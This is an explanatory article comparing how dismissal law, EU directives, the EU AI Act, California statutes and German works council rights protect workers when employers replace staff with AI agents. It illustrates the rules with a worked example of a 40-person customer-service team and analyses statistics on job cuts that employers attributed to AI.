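# Legal and contractual protections against AI-driven job loss: a comparison across countries

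## What can a law or contract protect when an employer adopts AI?

Legal and contractual protections against AI-driven job loss are rules that limit or delay an employer's decision to use AI for work that employees do now, or make that decision more expensive. Legislators wrote a few with AI in mind, but most are older and come from dismissal law, consultation duties and union contracts. They vary widely between countries and in what they protect. Some protect the job itself, some protect the worker's income, and some only give the worker a chance to hear about the plan in time to respond.

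Suppose a company has 200 employees at one site, 40 of them in customer service. It buys an AI agent, a program that can carry out a task with many steps by itself. For example, the agent can read a complaint, look up the order, issue a refund and write the reply. After a trial, the managers estimate that it can handle four-fifths of the team's cases. The company could respond in several ways. It could dismiss 30 of the 40 employees, or keep the team to check the agent's replies at a lower grade and lower pay. It could dismiss nobody and leave posts empty as people resign. It could also end its contract with the agency that supplies evening staff, or retrain people for work that the agent does badly.

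Displacement is the loss of a job, or of the work and pay attached to it, because AI or another machine now does the task. A demotion can therefore count as well as a dismissal. Older automation mostly affected routine work. *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market* (Goodger, Valetto and Kuiper, 2026) points out that generative AI is also useful for cognitive, non-routine tasks. Employers of analysts and copywriters therefore now face the same choices as employers of routine workers.

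### Managing workers and replacing them

Much of the new law on AI at work concerns algorithmic management, which is the use of software to hire, assign, monitor, rate, discipline or dismiss workers. This is a different problem from AI-driven job loss. In *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of a state bill on the subject, California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists three main functions of such software: ranking workers, predicting their behaviour and giving them directions. One hotel system sends housekeepers their next task as guests check in, and reorders the list as conditions change. At a delivery company, cameras in the vans marked drivers down when other cars cut them off, and the drivers lost their bonuses.

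In both cases a person still does the work, and the worry is that a program directs or judges that person badly, or in a way that nobody can check. A worker displaced by AI may have had an excellent score from a program, or none. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, treats the two problems separately. It describes excessive algorithmic management as a threat to job quality and workers' rights. On job loss, it stresses that the outcome depends not only on technology but also on companies' decisions, talks with workers and retraining policy.

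According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), California's SB 947, signed on 30 September, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, and requires a human to corroborate any such decision based primarily on one. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) says the human reviewer would look at evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews. All of this is evidence about one person's conduct or performance.

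Suppose a manager at the customer-service company reads the trial results, decides that the agent is cheaper, and signs 30 dismissal letters. A ban on dismissal by algorithm does not apply, because a person made the decision, for a reason unrelated to any employee's record. California's legislature needed a separate bill, SB 951, to address layoffs in which AI replaces jobs. That law adds information to the layoff notice but does not forbid the layoff.

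The same layoff can involve both algorithmic management and displacement. If a company cuts 30 of its 40 posts and lets a scoring program pick the ten people who stay, the picking is algorithmic management and the loss of the 30 posts is displacement. A rule on algorithmic management might change who loses their job, but it would not reduce the number of jobs lost.

### The ordinary law of dismissal

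The company's freedom to act depends first on general employment law, which in most places is decades older than the technology. In nearly all of the United States, employment is at-will by default, meaning an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid. The law forbids dismissing someone because of race, for instance, or in retaliation for a safety complaint, but it generally allows dismissing someone because software is cheaper.

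In most other rich countries, by contrast, an employer can dismiss a worker only for a reason that a court will accept. Economists call the laws that set the permitted reasons, procedure and cost of dismissal "employment protection legislation". Business need is usually an acceptable reason, and new technology can create that need, so these laws do not ban employers from replacing workers. However, the employer must justify the dismissal, and often wait or pay as well.

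An employer has extra duties to consult and notify when it dismisses enough people for business reasons to count as a collective redundancy. EU law lets member states choose between two thresholds. Under the first, the duties apply at a site with 100 to 299 workers when the employer dismisses at least 10% of them within 30 days. Under the second, they apply at a site of any size when the employer dismisses at least 20 people within 90 days. The customer-service company would meet both thresholds if it dismissed 30 people in a month, but neither if it dismissed 15 and waited 90 days before dismissing more.

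Collective agreements and works councils also protect workers. A collective agreement is a contract between a union and one or more employers on pay and working conditions. It can give workers more protection than statute does, and in the United States it commonly replaces at-will dismissal with a requirement of just cause. Employees of a workplace elect a works council, which has legal rights to information, consultation and, on some matters, consent. German and French law provides for works councils but US law does not, so an American employer without a union seldom has to consult an employee representative.

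Severance is money an employer pays a worker when it ends their job, usually more for longer service. US federal law does not require it. In other countries, a statute, a collective agreement, or a deal negotiated for a single round of dismissals may require it.

### Six kinds of protection

The rules that an employer may meet on the way from buying the agent to losing the staff fall into six kinds. In rough order of the moment at which they act, they are:

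1. Work reserved for humans. The rule takes a task away from AI however well AI can do it. California now bars lawyers from handing core legal work such as drafting briefs to AI, as *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) describes another law in the September package.
2. Consultation. The employer must explain its plan to workers' representatives and hear their answer before it decides, and may then go ahead anyway. A French company with at least 50 employees has to consult its works council before it introduces new technology.
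3. Consent or veto. Here the employer needs a yes. Under the Hollywood actors' contract, for example, a studio generally needs a performer's consent before it makes a digital replica of that performer.
4. Disclosure. The employer must tell workers or the state what part AI plays. This can happen at any stage, but in California's SB 951 it happens late, in the advance notice of a mass layoff, relocation or closure.
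5. Limits on dismissal. These act when the employer tries to end the contract. A German employer generally cannot dismiss someone for business reasons while it has a suitable vacancy for that person.
6. Payment or retraining. The job goes, and the employer or the state makes up part of the loss. The German social plan, an agreement that compensates workers for the harm done by a major change in the business, is the standard case.

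Only reserved work, a veto and a limit on dismissal can preserve a job against the employer's wishes. A veto does so only if it covers the decision to use the AI agent, which a right to refuse monitoring software, for example, does not. The other protections leave that decision with the employer and can only influence it. Consultation takes time, disclosure can embarrass the employer, and a large severance bill reduces what the agent would save.

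Disclosure and consultation have the least legal force of these kinds of protection, but there is some evidence that consultation does more than its legal force suggests. *Seizing the opportunities and managing the risks*, a study by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reports that workers fare better where employers consult them about AI, and also where they have received training. However, employers who consult may be those who would have treated their staff well anyway, and faring better means more than keeping a job. The finding is a reason to take consultation seriously, but it does not show that consultation would have saved any of the 30 posts.

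Where a protection acts also determines which ways of cutting staff it covers. A limit on dismissal doesn't stop a company from leaving posts unfilled, and severance doesn't help agency staff whose contracts end. Reserving work for people covers all these cases because a person must still do the task, whoever that person is, but it also stops the company from using an AI agent where the agent would do the job better.

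### How many job cuts employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work, publishes a monthly count of announced US job cuts by the reason employers give. Employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI from January through November 2026, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*).

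Job cuts attributed to AI did rise, but AI's 21% share of all announced cuts makes the rise look steeper than it was. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives 692,510 announced cuts for the eleven months, down 41% from 1,170,821 a year earlier. Cuts that employers attributed to AI rose by about 88,000, while cuts for all other reasons fell by half, from about 1.12 million to 550,000. If those other cuts had held steady, AI's share would have been about 11%.

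The count also varies widely from month to month. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that employers attributed about 24% of the cuts they announced through July to AI. For November alone, the share was 28%, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). By subtraction, only about 8,600 cuts were attributed to AI in August, September and October together, about 6% of all cuts in those months. AI agents did not get worse at their work in August, so a few large announcements, or a change in what employers chose to say, can evidently move this series more than the technology does.

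These are announcements, and some concern changes that are years away. Procter & Gamble said in November that it plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, as Blumenfeld notes. In that time, the company could cut jobs through retirements and unfilled vacancies as well as dismissals, or it could change its plan.

The reason for a job cut is harder to establish. The Challenger count records the reasons employers give, and Human Resources Director warns that it is not an independent measure of what drove each cut. Employers can overstate AI's part. A company that hired too many people or lost customers has an obvious motive to tell investors that automation was the reason. Other cuts are based on what managers expect AI to do in a few years, or help pay for spending on AI. Employers can attribute all of these cuts to "AI" in a press release, although no program has yet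 taken over anyone's tasks. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that the consumer-goods makers and insurers citing AI in November were tying it to long-term plans for how they get work done, so those cuts seem to be based at least partly on expectation.

Employers can also understate AI's role in job cuts. An employer that fears a union, a lawsuit or bad press can call the same cut a reorganisation, and gradual replacement usually needs no announcement. A WARN notice is the advance notice of a mass layoff or plant closing required by the US WARN Act and similar state laws. In 2025, New York's labour department changed the state's notice so that employers must disclose whether layoffs relate to AI. Giella reports that no notice cited AI in the year after the change. Employers across the country freely cite AI in public, so it seems likely that some in New York did not report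 it, though it is possible that AI caused none of those layoffs. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, points to the lack of clear guidance on what counts and on whether an answer is mandatory.

According to Xinhua's summary, SB 951 covers only job losses that result "wholly or substantially" from AI or other automation taking over the work. Job cuts made to pay for new data centres would seem to fall outside that wording, and so might cuts made in the hope that the agent will improve. Employers could therefore keep citing AI to shareholders and leave it off the notice without contradicting themselves.

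Broader labour statistics cannot show why an employer cut a particular team. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director in October that talk of AI replacing workers en masse does not match the data: "Simply put, we are not seeing that". US unemployment was 4.1% that month, which is consistent with her view, but the loss of 142,000 jobs over eleven months would hardly change the national rate.

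### General labour law and AI-specific rules

Few governments have written rules aimed at this kind of loss. OECD's *Recent policy developments on AI in the labour market* (2026) reviews recent measures in the G7 countries, the EU and several Latin American economies. It covers six areas, including automation, skills, privacy, safety and talks between employers and workers. In most of these areas, governments deal with AI mainly through the labour-market policies they already had. Policies that target AI by name are most developed for skills and adoption, and are still emerging in the other areas, particularly privacy, transparency and accountability.

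Skills policy belongs with payment and retraining among the six kinds. The G7 examples in the ILO and OECD's *Compendium of best practices* include updates to certificates and centres that track which skills employers want and deliver training. Adoption policy, by contrast, helps firms take up AI sooner. It may well be good policy, but it does not protect the 40 people in customer service, and it could make them need protection earlier.

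Ius Laboris' *Managing the Machine*, a survey of 29 firms in an international alliance of employment lawyers who advise employers, gives much the same picture. It finds that countries in every region rely on established employment and data-protection law. In addition, the EU has detailed binding rules, a number of countries in the Middle East and Asia-Pacific prefer guidance, and the United States has a patchwork of state and local law. The respondents' most common concerns were opaque automated decisions, the difficulty of contesting them, and bias, which are all problems of algorithmic management. Such problems were bound to dominate the answers because the survey asked about AI in personnel decisions, but the OECD review also finds little sign of a separate body of AI law for workers who lose their jobs.

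General law has one advantage for those workers. A rule that covers every dismissal for business reasons applies whether or not anyone can prove that AI was the cause, so an employer cannot avoid it by publicly attributing the job cuts to something other than AI. However, workers get only as much protection as their country already gave them. A Munich company with a works council would have to hold talks with the council before sending those 30 dismissal letters, while in Dallas, without a union contract, the letters could take effect the same day.

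## Does the EU AI Act stop employers from replacing workers with AI?

The EU AI Act does not stop employers from replacing workers with AI. Its workplace rules cover programs that select, direct or judge people, but not programs that simply take over their work. Two older EU directives, from 1998 and 2002, give workers some say when their jobs are at risk, whether or not AI is the cause.

The AI Act is a regulation, so it directly binds employers in all 27 member states. A directive sets a goal that each state has to write into its own law, so the rules can differ more between countries.

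The Act bans a few uses of AI and places no special duties on most others. High-risk systems fall in between. These are AI systems used for purposes that the Act lists as needing special safeguards. Most duties for these systems fall on the provider, the company that develops the system. Fewer fall on the deployer, the Act's word for an organisation that uses an AI system, such as an employer.

### Which workplace systems are high-risk

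Point 4 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers employment. It includes systems used in recruitment to target job advertisements, filter applications and evaluate candidates. It also includes systems that make decisions on existing workers' terms of work, promotion or termination, allocate tasks based on their individual behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate their performance.

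The AI agent in the customer-service example does none of this, since it only reads complaints and issues refunds. Its classification depends on what the provider intends it to do, not on how many jobs it could replace. The provider must design the agent so that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious, but this rule is meant to protect customers.

A small change in design can bring the same product under point 4. Suppose the agent passes the hardest complaints to the ten employees who remain. If it sends each complaint to whoever is free, it is not high-risk. If it matches complaints to employees by how fast each one works or how well they handle angry customers, it allocates tasks on the basis of individual behaviour and would normally be high-risk. The ten would then gain some rights, but these would not extend to the 30 who left.

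The list has gaps even for algorithmic management. A system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can avoid the high-risk label if it does not profile people. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that other tools do not meet the Act's definition of AI. For example, a scheduling program that only follows fixed rules written by a manager can determine someone's working week but falls outside that definition.

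### What an employer must do with a high-risk system

If the company uses an AI scoring program to pick the ten who stay, the Act treats the program as high-risk because it is used in decisions about termination. Article 26 requires the company, as the deployer, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for the task. The company must check that the data it feeds in are relevant and representative, and keep the program's automatic logs for at least six months. It must suspend use if it has reason to think the program poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

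Under Article 26(7), the company must also inform the affected workers and their representatives before it starts using the program, but the article does not require the company to consult them. The duty covers workers who will be "subject to the use" of a high-risk system. That phrase describes people whom a program scores or monitors, but does not naturally describe people whose work a program has taken over.

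Article 86 adds a right to an explanation after a decision has been made. A worker can ask for one when the employer has based the decision on a high-risk system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the worker considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation could be useful evidence if a worker who has lost their job claims discrimination or unfair selection. Article 86 does not give the worker a right to keep the job, and it does not apply if the employer closes the whole team without scoring anyone, because that decision is not based on a system's output.

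Breaching the deployer duties can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the duties are light. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, summarises the Act's demands on employers as informing workers beforehand and ensuring human oversight. It leaves out the duties to keep logs and check data, but those would not give workers any more influence over the decision.

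The Act also bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre, for example, may not use software that analyses its agents' voices for signs of anger or boredom. This limits surveillance, but it does not stop the call centre from replacing all its agents with AI.

Article 2(11) is more important for job loss. It leaves the EU and its member states free to adopt laws, or allow collective agreements, that better protect workers when employers use AI. A member state could therefore probably restrict the replacement of workers with AI without breaching the AI Act, although other EU law could still prevent it from doing so.

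### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

None of the Article 26 duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026.

| Workplace provision | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
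| Ban on inferring workers' emotions (Article 5) | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
| States' freedom to protect workers better (Article 2(11)) | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
| Measures to support staff's understanding of AI (Article 4) | Applies since 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Human oversight, logs and notice to workers (Article 26) | Waits until 2 December 2027 |
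| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | Probably of no use to workers until 2 December 2027 |

It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. It is in a different chapter from the employer's other duties, so a lawyer could argue that it does. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and a court may well decide that no workplace system counts as high-risk until the high-risk rules take effect.

The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments leave the wording of Articles 26 and 2(11) unchanged. They do weaken Article 4, which required employers to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Employers now only have to take measures that support this understanding, and they don't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a given level.

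In the regulation's preamble, the European Parliament and Council justify the delay by explaining that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, as were the national bodies and procedures for checking those systems. Without the delay, providers would have had to prove that their systems met requirements for accuracy or data quality before anyone had settled how to measure these, and this would have cost more than lawmakers had expected.

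This is a good reason to give providers more time, but a weaker reason to postpone Article 26(7), because a company needs no technical standard to tell its staff that a program will score them. Employers rely on the provider to tell them whether a system is high-risk in doubtful cases, but a program that ranks employees for dismissal is clearly high-risk.

Unions have mainly criticised other changes in the Omnibus. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026), both leaders of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), object that the Omnibus took machinery out of the high-risk rules that apply directly and gave the European Commission until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into machinery law. They describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. They complain that workers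 carry the risk while the rules are unfinished, and the same complaint applies to the postponed Annex III duties. In an October survey that Aloisi and De Stefano cite, 42% of small and medium-sized EU companies already used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% named performance monitoring among their current uses.

Until December 2027, workers who suspect that a program marked them for dismissal must rely mostly on the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. It lets people request the personal data that a company holds on them, and Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) cites a European Trade Union Institute study which finds that a separate Commission proposal to amend the GDPR would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU.

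The 16-month delay makes little difference to the people whose work the AI agent takes over. They may learn less about how the company chose whom to keep, but the Act would not have saved their jobs even if the delayed rules had taken effect in August 2026.

### The older law that applies to layoffs

The AI Act's preamble leaves existing duties to inform and consult workers in place. The main duties that apply to job loss come from the Collective Redundancies Directive (98/59/EC) and the Information and Consultation Directive (2002/14/EC).

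The 1998 directive covers dismissals for reasons unrelated to the individual worker, including replacement by software. It applies once dismissals reach whichever of two thresholds the state has chosen. The 30-day threshold depends on the size of the establishment, roughly the local unit where people work. It is 10 dismissals at establishments with 21 to 99 workers, 10% of the workforce at those with 100 to 299, and 30 dismissals at those with 300 or more. The 90-day threshold is 20 dismissals at an establishment of any size. States may also set stricter rules.

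An employer considering dismissals on this scale must consult the workers' representatives in good time and aim to reach an agreement. The talks must cover ways to avoid the dismissals or reduce their number, and ways to soften their effects, such as retraining. The employer must state in writing why it plans the dismissals, how many and what kinds of workers they affect, over what period they will happen, and how it proposes to select people and calculate any redundancy pay. It must also notify a public authority, and the dismissals normally cannot take effect until 30 days after this notice. A state may let the authority extend this period to 60 days.

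These duties would achieve little if employers could consult after making up their minds, and the EU's Court of Justice has limited this in two rulings. In *Junk* (2005), it held that an employer may give notice of dismissal only after it has finished consulting and has notified the authority. In *Akavan Erityisalojen Keskusliitto* (2009), it held that the duty to consult arises once a strategic decision compels the employer to contemplate or plan collective redundancies. Signing a contract for an AI agent looks like such a decision if the company's business case relies on cutting 40 salaries, but a company that said it bought the agent to support the team could argue that nothing compelled it to plan dismissals.

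The duties in the 2002 directive apply earlier, even if no one is dismissed. Each member state chooses whether they cover companies with at least 50 employees or establishments with at least 20. Employers must inform and consult employee representatives about how employment is likely to develop, especially where jobs are under threat, and about decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised. Representatives must get the information early enough to study it, and they are entitled to meet the relevant level of management and receive a reasoned reply to their opinion. Consultation on substantial changes to work must aim to reach an agreement.

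Under both directives, the employer can listen, reply and still go ahead. Both also leave the penalties for skipping the talks largely to member states. Some treat the dismissals as void, while others only award compensation.

A state can try to go further by letting an authority block collective redundancies. Greece did, and its labour ministry refused a cement maker permission to dismiss workers when it closed a plant. In *AGET Iraklis* (2016), the Court of Justice held that the 1998 directive does not in principle rule out such a power, but that the Greek system breached companies' freedom to do business across the EU. One of the ministry's criteria for refusing permission was the interests of the national economy, but a purely economic aim cannot justify restricting that freedom. The other two criteria, the situation of the company and conditions in the labour market, were too vague.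 A national law against AI layoffs would probably face the same challenge, despite Article 2(11) of the AI Act. To be upheld, the law would need precise criteria and a purpose that is not purely economic, such as protecting workers.

### An employer with 200 workers that replaces 40

Suppose the AI agent improves until it can handle all the customer-service cases, and the company decides to replace the whole team of 40. All 200 employees work at one establishment.

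If a company with 200 employees plans to replace 40 of them with an AI agent, the 2002 directive on informing and consulting employees applies first, because the company is above both of the directive's size thresholds. Replacing a fifth of the workforce threatens employment and substantially changes the organisation of work, so the company must inform and consult employees' representatives before it takes the final decision. The AI Act gives the 40 workers no further protection, because the agent is not high-risk.

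The 1998 directive applies as soon as the company contemplates the dismissals. Ten percent of 200 is 20, so 40 dismissals within 30 days are double both thresholds. The representatives can ask the company to keep some of the team for difficult complaints, or to retrain people for other departments. If the talks fail, the company notifies the authority and gives the workers notice. The dismissals can take effect 30 days after the notification, or later if the workers' notice periods are longer.

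The result changes if the company goes about the job cuts differently:

| What the company does | AI Act | Collective Redundancies Directive | Information and Consultation Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses all 40 within 30 days | No duty to the 40 | Consultation, notification, 30-day wait | Information and consultation |
| Dismisses 19, then 19, then 2, at 30-day intervals | No duty to the 40 | No duties under the 30-day count; full duties under the 90-day count | Information and consultation |
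| Leaves all 40 posts empty as people resign | No duty to the 40 | No duties | Information and consultation |
| Keeps 10 people and lets an AI scoring program choose them | Article 26 duties from December 2027 | Full duties, including disclosure of the selection criteria | Information and consultation |

Spacing the three rounds 90 days apart would also avoid the 90-day count, but the company cannot choose when that count starts. In *Marclean Technologies* (2020), the Court of Justice held that any run of consecutive days that includes the worker's dismissal can be used, whether the other dismissals came before or after it.

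Negotiating exits and cutting pay until people leave are two other ways around the threshold, but they work less well. If there are at least five true dismissals, contracts that end by agreement on the employer's initiative also count, so 15 dismissals and ten negotiated exits make 25. In *Pujante Rivera* (2015), an employer imposed a significant pay cut for business reasons and the worker ended the contract in response, which the court treated as a redundancy.

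The company using the scoring program in the last row has no duty under the AI Act to announce it before December 2027. But for a layoff of this size, a 1998 directive already requires the company to tell the workers' representatives in writing how it proposes to select people for dismissal. If the program's scores decide who goes, the company probably could not do this honestly without mentioning them. The directive therefore gives workers much of what they lost through the delay.

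### Where new EU proposals stand

In December 2025, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a directive on algorithmic management at work, because Parliament cannot propose laws itself. The Commission replied by letter on 10 March 2026 (European Commission, *Quality in employment and working conditions*, 2026). It is handling the subject within a broader package, the Quality Jobs Act.

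The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists five areas for the package: algorithmic management and AI, health and safety, subcontracting, fair digital and green transitions, and enforcement. The consultation of unions and employers ran until 28 September. According to Angene's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (2026), it was still undecided in late August whether the result would be one directive or several instruments.

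The chapter on algorithmic management would mostly help people who keep their jobs. The Commission wants more transparent automated decisions and protection for employees from excessive monitoring. Aloisi and De Stefano also want risk assessments, independent human review and collective bargaining over the introduction and design of these systems. They think workers who hear about a system shortly before its installation have no real influence. Earlier bargaining could also affect how many people the employer still needs, though job loss is not Aloisi and De Stefano's main concern.

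For displaced workers, the part on fair transitions matters more. Pape writes that the Commission could use it to involve workers earlier in company decisions under the existing consultation and redundancy directives. ETUC is asking for a right to training during working time, and Parliament made the same request in January 2026. BusinessEurope, which represents employers, warns that excessive regulation could harm the EU's competitiveness. IndustriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, reported that ETUC found the options in the July consultation too timid because they included measures short of legislation.

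Not every union prioritises AI. On 1 December, 800 workers rallied outside the Commission over the package. The construction workers' federation EFBWW lists their demands, which concerned subcontracting, labour agencies and inspections. The Commission had still not published its proposal. Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible, had hoped to publish it in early December, but on 7 December Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) gave the expected date as 15 December and reported that unions wanted the text reworked.

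Publishing a proposal would only start the legislative process. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive, which gives delivery riders and other platform workers rights to information about automated systems and to human review of important decisions, in December 2021. The deadline for member states to write it into national law came five years later, in December 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). At the same pace, a directive proposed in December 2026 would reach that deadline at the end of 2031.

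## What can works councils in Germany and France demand before AI is introduced?

A German works council can block software capable of monitoring staff until the employer agrees to rules for its use. It can also make the employer compensate people who lose their jobs, but it cannot veto the job cuts. A French works council can only give an opinion on new technology, but French judges have suspended AI tools that employers introduced before asking for that opinion.

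German works councils date from a 1920 law, according to Hogan Lovells' *Works Constitution in Germany* (2025). Today's rules are in the Works Constitution Act (BetrVG) of 1972. Employees can elect a council in any workplace with at least five permanent employees, though most workplaces have none. A council's power comes from co-determination, the right of employee representatives to share in certain management decisions. Unlike a union, it may not call a strike. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Act mentions AI in three provisions without defining it. Other provisions apply to AI only because they cover any new technology or any large job cut.

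### Which rights can block a system

On some matters the employer needs the works council's consent. If the two sides cannot agree, either can usually take the dispute to a conciliation board. Each side appoints the same number of members, and they must agree on an independent chair. If they cannot, the labour court appoints one. The members first vote without the chair. If they tie, they discuss the matter again and the chair joins the second vote. The two sides tend to vote as blocs, so the chair often decides. The employer pays the board's costs.

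Where the Act requires the works council's consent and the two sides cannot agree, the board's decision takes the place of an agreement. A works council can therefore delay a system and get conditions attached to it, but the board can overrule a refusal. On other matters, the board's proposal binds the employer only if both sides accept it.

| What the employer is doing | What the works council can demand | What happens if they disagree |
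|---|---|---|
| Planning to use AI (section 90) | Information, documents and consultation | The employer decides |
| Explaining the AI system (section 80(3)) | An expert at the employer's cost | The labour court can settle the terms |
| Introducing software able to monitor staff (section 87(1) no. 6) | Consent | The conciliation board decides |
| Writing guidelines for choosing whom to dismiss (section 95) | Consent | The conciliation board decides |
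| Changing work so that staff need new skills (section 97(2)) | A joint decision on training | The conciliation board decides |
| Planning a major change in the business (sections 111 and 112) | Talks about the change, and a social plan | The employer decides on the change; the board can impose the social plan |
| Dismissing someone (section 102) | A hearing beforehand | The employer decides |

### Information and an expert

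In Germany, the employer's duties begin at the planning stage. Section 90 of the Works Constitution Act covers plans for working procedures "including the use of artificial intelligence", in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation. The employer must give the works council the necessary documents and discuss the effects on employees early enough for the council's suggestions to influence the plan.

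*Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel et al., 2026), a guide from the digital-industry association Bitkom, explains that the employer must describe how the tool works and what it will change. The employer does not have to write new documents for the works council if none exist. A works council can go to court to get the information, but section 90 gives it no power to reject the plan.

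Companies with more than 100 permanent employees must also have a finance committee, whose members the works council appoints. Management has to tell the committee about plans to rationalise production or introduce new working methods. The committee meets monthly, so employee representatives may hear about an AI project before managers have chosen a supplier.

Few works councils could judge an AI system from its supplier's documents. They can normally bring in an outside expert only if they need one for their duties, but section 80(3) treats an expert as necessary whenever they have to assess AI, so the employer cannot object that the council already knows enough or could ask the company's own specialists. The two sides must still agree on the expert, the scope of the work and a proportionate cost. If the employer refuses, the council can ask the labour court to replace the employer's agreement.

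### Consent to software that can monitor staff

Section 87(1) no. 6 gives works councils their strongest power over most workplace software by requiring their consent to technical devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". German courts read this broadly. Gehrmann and colleagues explain that a system only has to be objectively capable of monitoring people, even if the employer does not intend to use it that way. A program that records which employee handled a case and how long it took will usually qualify.

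An employer that introduces an AI system without the works council's consent risks having to switch it off. According to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a works council can seek an injunction against the system's launch or continued use. A court may also find that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the system.

This power, the works council's strongest, depends on whether the software could monitor employees, not on how many jobs it threatens. Suppose an AI agent answers simple calls and passes the rest to employees, while recording how quickly each employee resolves them. The employer needs the council's consent because the records could be used to measure performance. If the agent instead answers every call and its records contain nothing about employees, the employer may not need consent under this provision, even though the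 agent could replace more people.

Even when the right applies, a conciliation board's rules would normally deal with monitoring. They might forbid managers to rank individuals or limit who can see the records. In December 2024 the regional labour court of Hesse narrowed their scope further by ruling that a works council cannot use this provision to force terms on data protection. Gehrmann and colleagues note that councils often ask for such terms, including deletion deadlines and rules on where the employer stores personal data.

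The right can still help save jobs indirectly. An employer that wants its new system running by spring may promise not to dismiss anyone for a year in return for the council's quick consent. But the council has to bargain for that promise, because section 87 does not entitle it to one.

The Hamburg labour court considered how far the consent right extends on 16 January 2024. A global maker of medical technology had allowed employees to use ChatGPT and similar tools voluntarily, through private accounts and at their own expense, and had published guidelines on its intranet. Fingerle and Schubert (2024) report that the works council sought a temporary injunction to ban the tools and make the employer remove the guidelines.

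The court refused because the employer could not see what employees did in their private accounts and so could not use the tools to monitor them. The court also treated the guidelines as instructions on how to do the work. Unlike rules on conduct, such instructions do not need consent.

The Hamburg ruling came from a first-instance court in urgent proceedings, and its reasoning depends on the accounts being private. That reasoning would not cover a company that buys ChatGPT licences and can see each employee's activity. Gehrmann and colleagues still cited the ruling for this exception in February 2026, two years later.

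### Selection guidelines and training

An employer needs the works council's consent to adopt general guidelines for choosing whom to dismiss. Section 95(2a) makes clear that this applies even if the employer uses AI to draw up the guidelines. Covington gives the example of a tool that filters employees for a redundancy selection. An employer would not normally need consent under section 95 for an AI office assistant that summarises documents.

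The works council can also demand guidelines when the employer has none if the workplace has more than 500 employees; in smaller workplaces, it must wait for the employer to propose them.

Such guidelines do not reduce the number of dismissals, so section 97(2) is more useful for keeping people employed. It applies when the employer changes employees' work so much that their skills no longer suffice. The employer and works council then decide on training together, and the conciliation board can impose a programme if they disagree. A call-centre worker who now has to check an AI agent's answers could receive training this way. It is less clear how far the right helps someone whose post disappears altogether, because there is no changed job to train them for.

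The works council can also propose ways to protect employment under section 92a, such as shorter hours, more part-time work or different investments. The employer must discuss the proposals and may reject any or all of them, but it must explain why, in writing if the workplace has more than 100 employees.

### Why the board can impose a social plan but not stop the job cuts

A large AI project may also count as a major change in the business under section 111. The section applies to companies with more than 20 employees who can vote in works council elections. It covers cutbacks in important departments, important changes in organisation and the introduction of entirely new work methods, if they could substantially harm a large part of the staff.

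The employer must then negotiate a "reconciliation of interests", an agreement on whether, when and how to make the change. The works council might propose cutting 60 jobs instead of 100, or waiting until more people retire. If talks fail, either side can go to the conciliation board, but here the board can only mediate. Once the employer has made a genuine attempt to agree, it can carry out its original plan.

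The social plan can include severance pay, moving costs or compensation for lower wages. If the employer and the works council cannot agree on a plan, the conciliation board can impose one. Under German law, the company still makes the business decision, but employees can recover part of their resulting losses.

The board must consider the employees' chances of finding other work, but it may not burden the company so heavily that it endangers the remaining jobs. It should also exclude people who refuse a reasonable job elsewhere in the company.

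The works council cannot always insist on a social plan. If the change consists only of staff cuts, the number of dismissals must reach a minimum set by section 112a. For a workplace with 250 to 500 employees, the minimum is 15% of staff or 60 people. Departures by agreement count as dismissals if the employer prompted them because of the change. Companies in their first four years are generally exempt, which could matter for a young firm that replaces its first support team with AI.

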